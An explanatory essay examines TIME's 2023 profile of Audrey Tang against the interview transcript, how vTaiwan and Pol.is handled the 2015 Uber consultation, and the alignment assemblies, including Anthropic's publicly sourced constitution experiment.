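# Audrey Tang in the TIME100 AI list of 2023: the profile and its case for public input into AI

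## What TIME published and what Tang said in the interview

Audrey Tang (born 1981) is a Taiwanese programmer and politician who served as Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs from August 2022 to May 2024. In September 2023, TIME put her on its first list of the 100 most influential people in artificial intelligence. Yasmeen Serhan, who covered foreign affairs for the magazine, wrote the short text about her ("the entry"). Serhan presents Tang as someone who uses AI to strengthen democracy and wants ordinary people to have a say in how AI behaves. The Ministry of Digital Affairs later published the interview behind the entry as *Interview with TIME* ("the transcript"). The transcript is several times as long as the entry and covers much that Serhan left out.

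TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023) places Tang under "Shapers", alongside Alondra Nelson, an American researcher and policy adviser, and Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are under "Leaders".

In *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*, TIME's editor in chief, Sam Jacobs (2023), wrote that editors and reporters spent months taking recommendations from dozens of sources. They cut hundreds of nominations down to the final list and interviewed nearly everyone on it. Jacobs also disclosed that the magazine's owners, Marc and Lynne Benioff, had invested in AI start-ups, and that Salesforce, which Marc Benioff runs, had invested in AI companies. He gives no measure of influence. Naina Bajekal, the executive editor who led the work, said the team wanted industry leaders,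 outsiders working on ethical questions, and innovators using AI on social problems, which sounds more like choosing people for a range of roles than ranking them. The interview does not seem to have been a test that Tang had to pass, since Serhan opened it by congratulating her on making the list.

### From g0v to the cabinet

Tang left school at 14 to program and spent the next two decades on open-source projects, according to a longer profile that TIME ran in May 2024. She came to politics through g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a Taiwanese community of volunteer programmers who build civic tools. Its members started in 2012 by making better versions of government websites and putting each one at the official address with a zero in place of the "o" in ".gov.tw".

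In March 2014, students in the Sunflower Movement occupied Taiwan's parliament to stop a trade pact with China. Tang left her job at a Californian software company and helped the protesters broadcast from the building throughout the 24-day occupation. In the interview, she described the movement as an unqualified success in which half a million people took to the street, protesters peacefully occupied parliament for three weeks, and "the demands were met".

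Reports from the time give a more complicated account than Tang's. The students first wanted the government to withdraw the pact, according to Associated Press' *Students end 24-day siege of Taiwan's Parliament*. They went home after the speaker of parliament promised to pass a law on public consultation first and to apply it to the pact before ratification. The Associated Press put the big rally at more than 200,000 people and VOA put it at 300,000. Half a million is the organisers' figure, while the police counted 116,000. Tang's main point has held up fairly well, because Taiwan never ratified the pact. But she offered the protest to Serhan as proof that "collective intelligence" can produce coherent demands, and it is weaker proof than her telling suggests because it ended in a compromise with one senior politician that gave the crowd less than it had asked for.

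The government then began looking for young activists. At the end of 2014 Tang became what she calls a "reverse mentor", a young adviser to Jaclyn Tsai, a minister without portfolio (a cabinet member with no ministry of her own). In that role she helped launch vTaiwan, a consultation process that g0v volunteers and the government began in 2014–15. It combined online opinion-gathering with public meetings. Tang became a minister without portfolio herself in 2016, aged 35, and moved to the new digital ministry in 2022. Since leaving the ministry she has served as an ambassador-at-large, and she received the Right Livelihood Award in 2025, according to *Audrey Tang*, from Columbia's Institute of Global Politics.

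Before joining the cabinet, Tang worked for six years with Apple's Siri team to adapt the voice assistant to the way people speak in different places. Serhan does not mention this work. Tang later insisted that AI should adapt to communities, not the other way round, which seems to apply the same idea more broadly.

### The entry, claim by claim

Serhan's central claim is that many politicians want to shield democracy from AI, while Tang is experimenting with ways to use AI to improve it. The claim about experiments is fair. Asked for examples, Tang described Talk to the City, a website where visitors can explore what citizens said in a consultation and question a language model that answers for each group of opinion. She also described Cofacts, a g0v fact-checking project whose volunteers had trained a model to give a first reply to disinformation. Serhan adds that Tang's experiments concern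 "AI regulation", which fits the transcript less well, because Tang talked mostly about how citizens want AI systems to behave. When she discussed regulation, she talked about laws that Taiwan had already amended.

The entry's main example is the alignment assembly, a public consultation, online or in person, on how AI should behave or be governed. Serhan writes that Tang worked with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit organisation, to introduce these assemblies in 2023. She says participants use a chatbot to engage with different arguments, then answer a survey by agreeing or disagreeing with statements such as "AI development should be slowed down by governments". Tang instead says that people first write and vote on statements, and that others can then use the chatbot to question the result. Either Serhan compressed the process or she was describing a different CIP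 exercise. Serhan also omits a detail that Tang stressed, that the participants themselves write the statements. Tang calls this a "wiki survey", and it matters because whoever writes a survey's questions strongly influences the answers.

Serhan also mentions in-person conversations in Taiwanese cities. Soon after the list came out, Tang told the Austrian newspaper *Salzburger Nachrichten* that the cities were Taipei and Tainan (Ministry of Digital Affairs, *Interview with Salzburger Nachrichten*).

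Serhan cites Taiwan's 2015 consultation on regulating Uber as a precedent, saying it brought the public's recommendations into government policy. Tang made a stronger claim in the interview, saying vTaiwan had "successfully resolved" the issues around Uber.

Readers can check the profile's claim about radical transparency, Tang's practice of publishing records of her meetings. Serhan writes that these records, including the one of her own interview with Tang, often go "directly" to the ministry's website. "Often" is accurate, since not every meeting was published. Tang recalled in an interview on archive.tw (2025) that at first only her own office did this, because a stenographer had to sit in and type everything. The practice later spread to cabinet meetings and other important ones, but it never came close to covering them all.

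The word "directly" is more doubtful. Before Serhan asked any questions, Tang told her that the ministry would hold the transcript until TIME had published, and that Serhan could co-edit it. Tang routinely makes this offer. Foresight Institute's *Tools for Openness* describes a ten-day period of co-editing before release. In archive.tw's *Interview with Aleenah* (2025), Tang told another journalist that she could "edit out or rephrase anything". The Ministry of Digital Affairs' record of a meeting with James Hairston, who led international policy at OpenAI, shows that Tang invited him to remove whatever he considered sensitive, including his own questions. The public therefore gets a version both sides have agreed to. This hardly matters for a newspaper interview, but it matters more when the visitor comes from an AI company, because readers cannot see what the visitor took out.

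Tang told Salzburger Nachrichten that a press report is a "compression" that loses nuance, whereas a full record lets people see why and how officials made a decision. She admitted that few citizens will read a long transcript for its own sake, and the readers she has in mind are journalists and researchers who want to look into the background of a story.

The entry ends with Tang's proposal for retraining. If a community feels that mainstream AI harms it, Tang says, its members should be able to reach a rough consensus (agreement broad enough to act on, without unanimity), and "then we can retrain AI models" or work with the companies to fit AI to local needs. Tang is describing a possibility. Serhan gives no example of a model retrained this way, and Tang gave none in the interview. The Cofacts model is the closest example, but its volunteers trained it on their own fact-checks, without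 an assembly.

### What changed between the interview and the page

Serhan quotes Tang twice, and neither quotation exactly matches the transcript. In the first, Tang says public input "makes the AI development more democratic", but the transcript reads "makes AI development democratic". The printed wording is a weaker claim, so it is easier to defend.

The quotation's context changed more than its wording. In the entry, it follows a description of a survey and some meetings. In the interview, Tang had just explained a plan to go further, in which participants would spend a whole day agreeing on norms and the record of what they agreed would be used to train a "constitutional AI" model, a language model trained to follow a written list of principles. When Tang then said that the people themselves, and not just a few engineers, would decide how AI behaves, she meant it almost literally, whereas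 in the entry the same words express a hope.

The second quotation, about retraining, leaves out three phrases from the transcript. In the first, Tang explains epistemic injustice, a wrong done to people as knowers, as "writing off the knowledge and wisdom that they have". In the second, she names alignment assemblies as the way for a community to respond. In the third, she describes rough consensus as "the general direction where they expect AI to behave". Without these phrases, the entry leaves a philosophical term unexplained, and readers have to guess that the assemblies described two paragraphs earlier are supposed to lead to the retraining.

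Serhan and Tang could both edit the transcript before it was published, so TIME may have cut the missing phrases, or somebody may have added them to the transcript later as clarifications. It is impossible to tell which without the sound recording, so it would be a mistake to blame Serhan.

Anyone editing the transcript afterwards is unlikely to have added whole topics, so Tang probably did raise the ones missing from Serhan's entry. Tang named vTaiwan and Pol.is, the open-source software in which people write short statements and vote on each other's, but Serhan mentions neither. Tang also presented all her other points as part of what she called "democratic alignment", which has two pillars: everyone should have the means to adapt AI to their own liking, and communities should have a way to decide together how it ought to behave. The entry includes only the second pillar and doesn't use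 the term.

Tang also contrasted Taiwan with Beijing, which she said had responded to the problems of social media with top-down censorship while Taiwan taught schoolchildren to check facts. The profile leaves this out, which is a little surprising because Serhan had told Tang that she specialized in democracy and authoritarianism. It also omits the "race to safety", Tang's phrase for governments agreeing quickly on the most immediate AI harms, such as voice-cloning scams and election interference. Tang repeated this appeal in Washington two weeks after the list came out, and also talked to Meta executives there about evaluating AI systems, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Minister Audrey Tang Attends Global Emerging Technology Summit* (2023).

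The profile's most consequential omission is that OpenAI and Anthropic were taking part in the alignment assemblies. At the end of the interview, when Serhan asked whether she had missed anything, Tang said that her ministry was formally a partner in the assemblies and named the two companies alongside it. Without this, the line about "a few engineers in the top labs" reads like a challenge from outside those labs. The companies' involvement does not make the assemblies a sham, and it may make the companies more likely to use the results. But readers need to know about it to judge how independent the assemblies were.

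The entry therefore presents Tang as a democratic experimenter, while the transcript also shows her as a regulator. She said that AI took up about half her working time and touched all three parts of her ministry's mandate: participation, industry and cybersecurity. She spoke of amending the law to counter the use of generative AI in election fraud, revenge pornography and financial scams, and of sharing threat data with other democracies. Some of this selection comes from fitting a long talk into a few paragraphs, and Serhan had said beforehand which angle interested her. That angle is also the most distinctive thing about Tang, since plenty of governments were amending laws in 2023.

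### What a place on the list shows

Tang's inclusion shows that TIME's editors, after a serious search, thought Tang belonged among a hundred people worth knowing about. Jacobs calls the list a "map" of relationships and power centres, which can show a person's position without showing what they have changed. Publications also choose people for such lists in very different ways. In 2019 Tang was one of Foreign Policy magazine's top 100 global thinkers, and Taipei Times (2019) reported that she was chosen through an online readers' poll.

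The people on such lists also hold different kinds of power. Focus Taiwan's *C.C. Wei, Jensen Huang, Lisa Su among Time's 100 most influential* (2024) reported that a year later TIME put C.C. Wei, the head of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, under "Leaders". Wei could slow AI development by shipping fewer chips, while Tang had ministerial powers inside Taiwan but had to rely on persuasion abroad.

A listing does help with persuasion. Dorina Pascher, a journalist at the Salzburger Nachrichten, remarked on how few politicians were on the list and asked Tang about those who focus on "shielding" democracy from AI, which is Serhan's contrast almost word for word. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Ambassador Audrey Tang* cites the listing as recognition of her "profound impact" in using technology for the public good. Serhan made no such claim, so this treats an editorial choice as a finding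 about results.

The results of Taiwan's experiments in digital democracy are much harder to establish. In TIME's 2024 profile, Sara Newland, a political scientist at Smith College, warned against overstating them. She said the experiments may have helped make the island well governed, or may have come about because it already was.

The Ministry of Digital Affairs published a conversation that is better evidence of Tang's influence on AI than the TIME list is. In it, Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Tang that he wanted to learn from her experience with Pol.is because he and his colleagues were considering how far a broader public could help settle questions of AI policy. So at least one leading laboratory sought her advice, though asking for it did not commit OpenAI to following it.

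## Rough consensus: how vTaiwan and Pol.is handled Uber

In the summer of 2015, vTaiwan held a consultation on whether UberX, Uber's service using private cars and non-professional drivers, should have to obey the same laws as taxis. Tang's reputation for this kind of work rests largely on that consultation, which is the usual example of what Tang means by rough consensus.

The term "rough consensus" comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, the volunteer body that writes the internet's technical standards. Its working groups can reach rough consensus even if some objectors remain unhappy, as long as the chair judges that the group has properly answered their objections. The chair may first ask people to hum for or against a proposal, but the group does not decide by counting votes. vTaiwan's volunteers also experimented with humming, according to *vTaiwan* (Barry, 2016).

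A proposal can win a majority vote even if one camp detests it, as long as the other camp is bigger. Rough consensus requires support from both camps but not from everyone, so a single holdout cannot block it, as they could under a unanimity rule. Pollsters put fixed questions to a representative sample and report how opinion divides, whereas people seeking rough consensus are looking for something they can act on together. In Noema's *The Frontiers Of Digital Democracy*, Tang argues for rough consensus on the grounds that people agree on most issues most of the time and are polarized on very few.

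### The stages of a vTaiwan consultation

In December 2014 Jaclyn Tsai, the minister Tang advised, asked a g0v hackathon to build a platform where the whole country could discuss policy. Barry reports that Tsai offered in return to make the results binding on the government, but the commitment Barry describes in 2016 is weaker.

By then a consultation had four phases. Organisers opened a Pol.is survey and spread it through Facebook advertisements and networks of interested groups. Scholars and officials then answered the main points at a public meeting, which the organisers broadcast. Next, the parties most affected met face to face, in a meeting that volunteers and officials chaired together and others could follow online. Finally, the government either acted on the points of consensus or explained, point by point, why it could not yet do so.

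vTaiwan originally ran on an ordinary discussion forum. Three volunteers moderated it full-time, and only tens of people took part in a typical consultation. Barry says participation grew a hundredfold after vTaiwan switched to Pol.is.

Tang said in a talk published on archive.tw that the existing process did not work for Uber, because its legitimacy came from every domestic party taking part. Uber was a foreign company and could stay away. No ministry wanted to take up the topic either, according to a case study by Atlee in *Real-World Examples*, which Tang checked. The volunteers therefore went directly to drivers and passengers.

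### How Pol.is turns votes into groups

A participant in Pol.is sees one short statement at a time and presses "agree", "disagree" or "pass". Participants can also add statements, but they can't reply to one another. Tang told MIT Technology Review (*The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws*, 2018) that the lack of replies takes away much of a troll's motivation. Pol.is also leaves out replies so that all the data fit into a table, with a row for each person and a column for each statement, which software can analyse easily.

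*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes how the software processes votes. The software counts an agreement as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. If someone has not seen a statement, it uses that statement's average vote. It leaves out anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements.

The software then applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which people's votes differ most. Pol.is uses the top two as the axes of a map, so that people who vote alike appear close together. Filling gaps with averages pulls infrequent voters towards the middle of the map. To correct for this, the software multiplies each person's distance from the centre by the square root of the ratio of total statements to statements that person voted on. Somebody who voted on 25 statements out of 100 therefore ends up twice as far from the centre.

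Pol.is then uses k-means to sort the points on the map into opinion groups, assigning each point to the group with the nearest centre and recalculating the centres until they settle. It tries two, three, four and five groups and picks the number that best combines closeness within groups with distance between them. Because the minimum is two, the published method will report a division even when opinion runs along a smooth spectrum.

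None of these steps uses the text of the statements, so Pol.is worked in Chinese without adaptation. For the same reason, the software has no information about why people voted as they did.

### Scoring agreement across groups

To find common ground, Pol.is estimates for each group the chance that a member will agree with a statement, and multiplies the estimates together:

score = product, over all groups, of (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

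The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted and keep a small number of votes from producing extreme values. Passes count as votes, so they lower the score. *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Pol.is, gives the same formula in words and presents it as a guard against the "tyranny of the majority".

Suppose there is one group of 100 people and another of 50, and everybody votes on three statements.

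| Statement | Agrees in group of 100 | Agrees in group of 50 | Overall agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 20 | 67% | 0.32 |
| Y | 65 | 32 | 65% | 0.41 |
| Z | 98 | 22 | 80% | 0.43 |

X beats Y in a simple count, but Y has the higher score because most people in both groups accept it, as the designers intended. Z exposes a weakness in the method. It has the highest score even though most of the smaller group did not agree with it, because near-unanimity in the larger group offsets the smaller group's low agreement. A group can block a statement by rejecting it outright, but not merely by being unenthusiastic. The Computational Democracy Project also acknowledges that the score can change a good deal depending on how the software draws the groups.

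It is unclear whether this score was used in the Uber case. Small and colleagues described it six years later without saying when they had introduced it. Atlee reports a simpler rule for 2015, under which a statement went onto the agenda for the face-to-face meeting if more than 80% of contributors agreed with it. Participants had a tab showing opinions shared across groups, so the aim was the same, but an 80% threshold protects a minority less reliably than the score does when one group is much larger than the other.

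### The Uber consultation

A moderator entered the first statements on 30 June 2015, voting officially opened on 15 July, and the exercise ran for about a month. The organisers invited taxi and Uber drivers and bought Facebook advertisements to reach men and women in different parts of the country. This drew a varied group of participants, but not a representative sample. The organisers warned on the consultation page, *UberX 自用車載客* ("UberX: private cars carrying passengers"), that the system was not meant for counting heads.

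*Sorting a Public?*, Moats and Tseng's study of the case, gives the usual figures of 1,737 participants, 47,539 votes and 196 comments. Other accounts give much higher participant totals, and Bertelsmann Stiftung reports more than 4,500. Most likely, some writers counted everyone who opened the survey and others counted only those who voted. *Independent Research* (2022), a personal blog, lists a Pol.is report with 4,844 participants, of whom the software had grouped only 1,275. The participant numbers in Moats and Tseng's data also run past 2,500, well above their total. Small and colleagues kept 1,238 people and 98 comments for the analysis.

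Two groups soon formed. Atlee reports that 75% of one group wanted Taipei to cancel Uber's company registration, and 77% of the other would still call an Uber even with plenty of taxis in the street. The main axis of the map, for or against Uber, accounted for 22% of the variation in votes. The other axis concerned attitudes to regulation and accounted for only 6.2%, partly because most people on both sides favoured some regulation. The map therefore left out more than two thirds of the variation, though it captured the main disagreement.

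By the end, seven statements had almost universal approval, according to MIT Technology Review. They included calls for fair regulation, registration of private cars that carry passengers, and freedom for drivers to work with several fleets and platforms. Small and colleagues found that both groups also wanted liability insurance and put safety first. People who disagreed about whether taxi drivers had bad manners could agree that taxi service needed to improve.

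Tang then chaired a two-hour meeting with Uber, taxi companies, academics and officials, while 1,875 people watched online. Uber agreed to hand over its international insurance policy and to coach its drivers to get professional licences. One taxi fleet promised better service if its fares could rise and fall with demand. The participants reached much of their agreement in this meeting, where they could bargain and answer one another.

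*Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) argues that the makers of Pol.is have turned consensus from something people achieve by talking into a pattern that a computer finds in their votes. Connor quotes the leader of a Dutch civic association that stopped using the software because he saw no real connection between its "consensus" statements. Her argument is persuasive about Pol.is used alone, but less so about vTaiwan, which used the survey to set an agenda and left the agreement to a meeting.

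### Who wrote the consensus?

In the popular account, the participants moved toward agreement on their own. MIT Technology Review describes members of the two groups trying to win over each other's supporters by posting about shared concerns, such as passenger safety and insurance. Moats and Tseng, who obtained day-by-day data from the exercise, give a less tidy account.

Moats and Tseng begin with the question, which was whether UberX needed to follow the same laws as taxi and car-rental companies. They think its yes-or-no form may have encouraged two camps from the start. The makers of Pol.is seem to share the general worry, since Small and colleagues advise against narrow binary questions.

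The software found four groups on the first day of voting, three on the second and two on the third. Moats and Tseng drew networks linking participants to the comments they agreed with, and found many links across the supposed divide. Members of the "anti-Uber" group often liked Uber's prices and flexible work, while the "pro-Uber" group wanted insurance and compliance with local rules. Comments that simply praised or attacked Uber became common shortly after the software settled on two groups. Moats and Tseng suspect that showing people two distinct groups reinforced the division, but they say they cannot confirm this from the data.

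They acknowledge that their networks leave out disagreements. This matters because two groups can agree with many of the same statements and still be divided by the ones they reject. The evidence shows that "pro-Uber" and "anti-Uber" are crude labels, but it doesn't show that the software invented the split.

The moderation is a bigger problem for the popular story. Moats and Tseng's appendix lists 145 comments, identifies each author by number and marks the comments that a moderator removed. A count of those marks gives 65 removals. Of the 80 comments that stayed up, 44 came from the moderator's own account. Many of these were shorter or clearer versions of something a participant had written, and most of the removed comments were long, repetitive or off the point. But the moderator had also entered a statement about insuring Uber drivers two weeks before voting opened, so insurance had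 been raised before anybody needed to win over the other side. Two of the three shared statements that MIT Technology Review quotes, on fair regulation and on working with several companies, also appear to match entries from the moderator's account.

Atlee adds that the three ministries had quietly put their concerns into the opening statements. He sees this as a sensible way to save face, and it probably was. So when the public "recommended" insurance and registration, it was partly approving ideas that officials had supplied. The votes were genuine, and participants could have rejected those ideas. But Tang told Serhan that the people taking a wiki survey write its statements, which was only about half true in her best-known case.

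The Computational Democracy Project, which makes Pol.is, has given little answer. Its *Criticisms of the Methodology*, a short placeholder, concedes that observers have "reasonably asked" whether the tool surveys opinion or develops consensus, and that showing people results while they vote raises questions about influence. It does not mention Moats and Tseng. Connor wrote to the organisation and got no reply.

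### Did the recommendations become policy?

Serhan's claim that the public's recommendations entered government policy is largely right. According to Barry, the government promised that taxis would no longer have to be yellow and that app-based taxis could operate if they did not undercut metered fares. Apps would have to show the driver's identity, an estimated fare and customer ratings, and companies would report each ride for tax. In late 2016 the transport ministry created a new class of "multi-purpose" taxi that broadly matched these promises.

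Uber at first kept running UberX with private cars rather than move into the new category. In December 2016, parliament raised the maximum fine for unlicensed passenger transport to NT$25 million, then roughly US$780,000, and Uber suspended its service in February 2017. It returned two months later by working with licensed car-rental companies, whose cars and drivers operated like taxis but under different rules. Taxi drivers objected, and in 2019 the transport ministry ended this arrangement with a rule that became known as the "Uber clause", which required rental companies to charge by the hour or day. Uber's drivers protested, but the company moved its business to multi-purpose taxis.

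On archive.tw, Tang has since described Uber as a registered taxi fleet, Q Taxi, that never charges less than the metered fare. Established taxi companies also take bookings through Uber's app, and the same law lets rural co-operatives charge for rides. So the settlement has lasted, and it resembles what the 2015 participants asked for.

Her explanation of how this happened is harder to accept. In another talk she said that Uber became a taxi company "not because we forced them to" but because social norms required it. But Taiwan fined Uber heavily enough to make it leave the country, then banned its next business model, which looks very much like force. Atlee similarly describes Uber negotiating its way to legality over a couple of years, and leaves out the fines and the suspension.

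The consultation's most likely contribution was to the design of the legal category that Uber eventually joined. It gave the transport ministry public backing for loosening the taxi rules as well as enforcing them. Without that backing, the ministry might have avoided loosening them, since taxi drivers had already surrounded the ministry to demand that it declare UberX illegal. Parliament and the ministry got Uber to comply over four years, and they might well have done so without the consultation. Tang's statement to Serhan that vTaiwan had "successfully resolved" the Uber issues credits the consultation with both the new rules and Uber's compliance.

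### "A tiger without teeth"

The government chose to follow through on Uber, but nothing obliged it to, whatever Tsai had offered at the hackathon. The proposal from the next prominent case never became law. In March 2016 about 450 people used vTaiwan to discuss online alcohol sales, a subject that had been stuck for years. They proposed limiting sales to a few platforms, requiring payment by credit card, and having buyers collect their purchases at convenience stores, where it would be hard for a child to pick them up. The government put this into a draft bill within weeks. Then a new president, Tsai Ing-wen, took office and withdrew all pending bills, including this one. Barry had counted it among vTaiwan's successes in August 2016.

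Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped set up vTaiwan, called it "a tiger without teeth". C.L. Kao, a co-founder of g0v, warned that a process whose results the government ignores may come to look like "openwashing", a pretence of openness. Both spoke to MIT Technology Review in 2018, when vTaiwan claimed on its website that it had handled 26 cases and that 80% of them had led to "decisive government action". That figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether a bill that died in parliament counts as decisive action. The government had also limited the process to digital matters, where likely participants were comfortable online. Kao thought it should have tried pension and labour reform, which mattered to far more people.

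Some of the effort went into Join, a government petition platform that also uses Pol.is. An agency that agrees to take part must respond point by point to any petition with more than 5,000 signatures, though it need not do what the petitioners ask. By 2018 Join had nearly five million users, compared with about 200,000 people who had ever taken part in vTaiwan. Karen Yu, a legislator from the governing party, said then that vTaiwan had at times come "close to death".

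vTaiwan has survived, at least as a project. The Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan* lists it as ongoing, and *Online participation. A three-dimensional approach to study digital political platforms*, which draws on interviews up to 2025, treats it as one of four emblematic cases. Tang (2025) says that the digital ministry gave such work a regular budget from 2022, after years of her paying for her own official travel. But the laws that people cite as vTaiwan's achievements, on Uber, closely held companies and financial experiments, all date from its first few years. Its current standing rests much more on those laws and on interest from abroad than on any recent influence over Taiwanese legislation.

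## Alignment assemblies: what they asked and what they changed

By 2023 Tang had begun using vTaiwan's methods to ask people how AI should behave. She did this through alignment assemblies, a format that the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) devised and named. Most assemblies ended in a report, but Anthropic used one principle from an assembly in a model it released to the public. Taiwan passed a law on fraudulent advertisements a few months after another, although part of the law's content predated the assembly.

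### What counts as an alignment assembly

Divya Siddarth, a former social scientist at Microsoft, and Saffron Huang, a former research engineer at Google DeepMind, launched the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) in August 2022. According to CIP's *We should all get to decide what to do about AI*, "alignment" stands for bringing technology into line with collective values, and "assemblies" for bringing ordinary people together, online or across a country, in a conversation they help to guide. Tang was one of five people on the team, so she helped run the assemblies as well as lending them her ministry's name, and her later praise for the results was not independent.

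An alignment assembly is much looser than a citizens' assembly. In a citizens' assembly, a government sets the question and a lottery picks the members, usually 36 to 60 of them. They hear experts and deliberate over several sessions, perhaps six full days spread over some months, according to the Democracy Institute's *Citizens' Assembly*. In CIP's two large American assemblies of 2023, nearly everyone just voted on short statements online, though unlike in an opinion poll, participants could add statements of their own. The format also differs from the feedback that AI companies collect from users, because CIP published the results and looked for what it called a "committed audience", an organisation that promised beforehand to consider the findings and reply, without having to act on them.

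In a talk on archive.tw, Tang later described alignment assemblies as "a statistically representative slice of the public" deliberating in groups over several rounds. Taiwan's 2024 assembly came close to that description, but the ones TIME wrote about did not.

### The survey that TIME described

Serhan wrote that participants engaged with arguments through a chatbot and then took a survey, whereas in Tang's account the voting came first. Tang's order matches what Taiwan did. *Democratizing AI*, Yen-Lin Huang's (2023) speech note on the Taiwanese pilot, describes a Pol.is vote whose results the organisers then loaded into Talk to the City, a tool built by the AI Objectives Institute. The tool groups statements and votes into clusters by theme, and Huang calls the chatbot that answers for each cluster a "virtual collective opinion leader".

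Tang valued the tool because it could answer questions at any hour without a professional moderator. But participants in Pol.is leave only short statements and votes. If a visitor asks a cluster "why do you believe this?", as Tang suggested to Serhan, the model may well generate reasons no participant gave.

Serhan may have had a different exercise in mind. CIP also ran a survey page, *Share your views on Generative AI*, which offered article summaries written by ChatGPT. This is closer to her description, though she described a conversation rather than a summary, and nothing confirms that she meant this page.

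One of the two survey statements in the TIME entry called for governments to slow AI down, and the other said that people would have to "accept a lower level of transparency than we are used to". Neither can be traced to a particular assembly. The entry doesn't include participants' responses, and no results for either statement have been found elsewhere.

### Policymakers first, then a thousand Americans

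The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) and Tang held the first assembly in late March 2023, around the Summit for Democracy, an international meeting initiated by the White House. According to CIP's list *Alignment Assemblies*, the assembly asked what policymakers around the world thought generative AI would do to democracy, so the participants were not ordinary people. The list doesn't give the number of participants. Tang later mentioned that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took part.

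Participants wrote statements in Pol.is and voted on them. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Committee on Generative AI*, from late 2023, Tang reported that participants agreed more than they disagreed and that all sides saw deepfakes and election disinformation as near-term risks. She credited principal component analysis with revealing the consensus, but that technique identifies differences, so the evidence for agreement has to come from the vote counts. Tang and her colleagues gave the findings to leading laboratories and encouraged them to hold more detailed discussions.

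OpenAI committed to hearing the results of the next assembly. Over two weeks in June 2023, CIP asked 1,000 Americans what they wanted to ensure so that AI would be safe for the public. The sample matched the census on age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on AllOurIdeas, a wiki survey, by choosing between two statements at a time. The software ranks each statement by its wins and losses.

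The Collective Intelligence Project supplied 92 of the 136 statements and participants wrote the other 44, according to its *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023). The five highest-ranked statements all came from participants, which is decent evidence for letting people write their own. The top statement was that people should fully understand these systems and not rely on something they don't understand. The second was a call for sufficient regulation. A call to scrap regulation and let AI "run wild" ranked last.

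CIP's method does not fully support its conclusion that people "categorically reject" a Wild West for AI. A voter who prefers one statement to another may like both or neither, and a question about making AI safe puts answers that oppose safety rules at a disadvantage. The moderators had also removed statements they could not act on, including one that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL", so anyone who held that view had no way to register it. The narrower finding, that participants ranked oversight and public understanding above any single risk, seems sound.

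Six participants then discussed the results with OpenAI. CIP chose them from the first volunteers to respond, after short conversations to check that they were serious. One, who used ChatGPT daily, compared it to satellite navigation, which had stopped people from memorising routes, and said she saw herself "falling into that same trap".

CIP made six recommendations, including tests for overreliance, monitoring of models after release, and evidence that companies enforce their own usage rules. CIP had said the results would inform OpenAI's evaluations and its criteria for releasing models. In its printed reply, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation, listed work already under way, and committed to "advancing research initiatives" in line with the report. It did not name any test it would build or any release it would handle differently.

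### Taiwan's Ideathon and workshops

Taiwan's digital ministry became a formal partner on 25 May 2023, as it announced in *The Ministry of Digital Affairs has Partnered with the International Organization* (2023). That July it began its own pilot at the Ideathon, an event for proposing ideas about AI. The attendees, who were self-selected and interested in the subject, used Pol.is to discuss copyright, compensation, bias and the use of AI in public services. The ministry then held day-long workshops in Taipei and Tainan in August and September.

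Tang told Serhan that the record of these workshops would be used to train a model to behave "exactly the way the workshop's participants agreed". The ministry later summarised the participants' conclusions in *The moda hosts online citizens' deliberative assembly*: AI will change working conditions, individuals need to keep learning, industry will upgrade, and the country needs suitable systems or rules. It is hard to see how anyone could train a model on conclusions this general.

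Tang nevertheless said in late 2023 that the workshops had been used to draw up a "collective constitution" for TAIDE, a government-backed Taiwanese language model. She did not explain how the discussions were used in its training. CIP had promised that the pilot's results would go into government policy within a year, but neither its list of assemblies nor the ministry's *Alignment Assemblies* page identifies a policy that resulted from the pilot.

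### Anthropic's public constitution

The most rigorous assembly was an experiment that CIP ran with Anthropic. The results came out in October 2023, a month after the TIME list. Anthropic trained its Claude models with constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares pairs of possible answers, picks the one that better fits a written principle, and learns from those choices. Anthropic's staff had compiled the principles, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. CIP and Anthropic wanted to know what would happen if the public wrote them.

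For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. They could not balance the sample by race because the survey company didn't track it. They also screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used a version of Pol.is that required them to vote on 30 statements before adding any. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and anything a constitution could not control, which left 275 statements.

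The researchers then ranked the statements by their Pol.is score for agreement across groups. Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they went down the ranking until they had 95 too, which put the cut-off at 0.723. Since the software had found two opinion groups, a statement needed about 85% agreement in each, or somewhat less in one and more in the other. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, argues that the process still amounts to "a kind of rule by the majority". The required majority was large, but people whose statements fell below the cut-off had no say in the final text.

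Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Such general wording is easy to agree with. Nobody voted on what a model should do when respect and honesty conflict, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve such conflicts.

About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, including for people with disabilities. It also described desired behavior more often than behavior to avoid. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the random seeds.

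| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU), correct | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), correct | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The Elo ratings come from people who chatted with two models at once and chose the better reply. A gap of 22 points means they preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time. The original table labels the last row "Harmfulness", which would make a higher rating worse, but the researchers treat a higher rating as better in their discussion.

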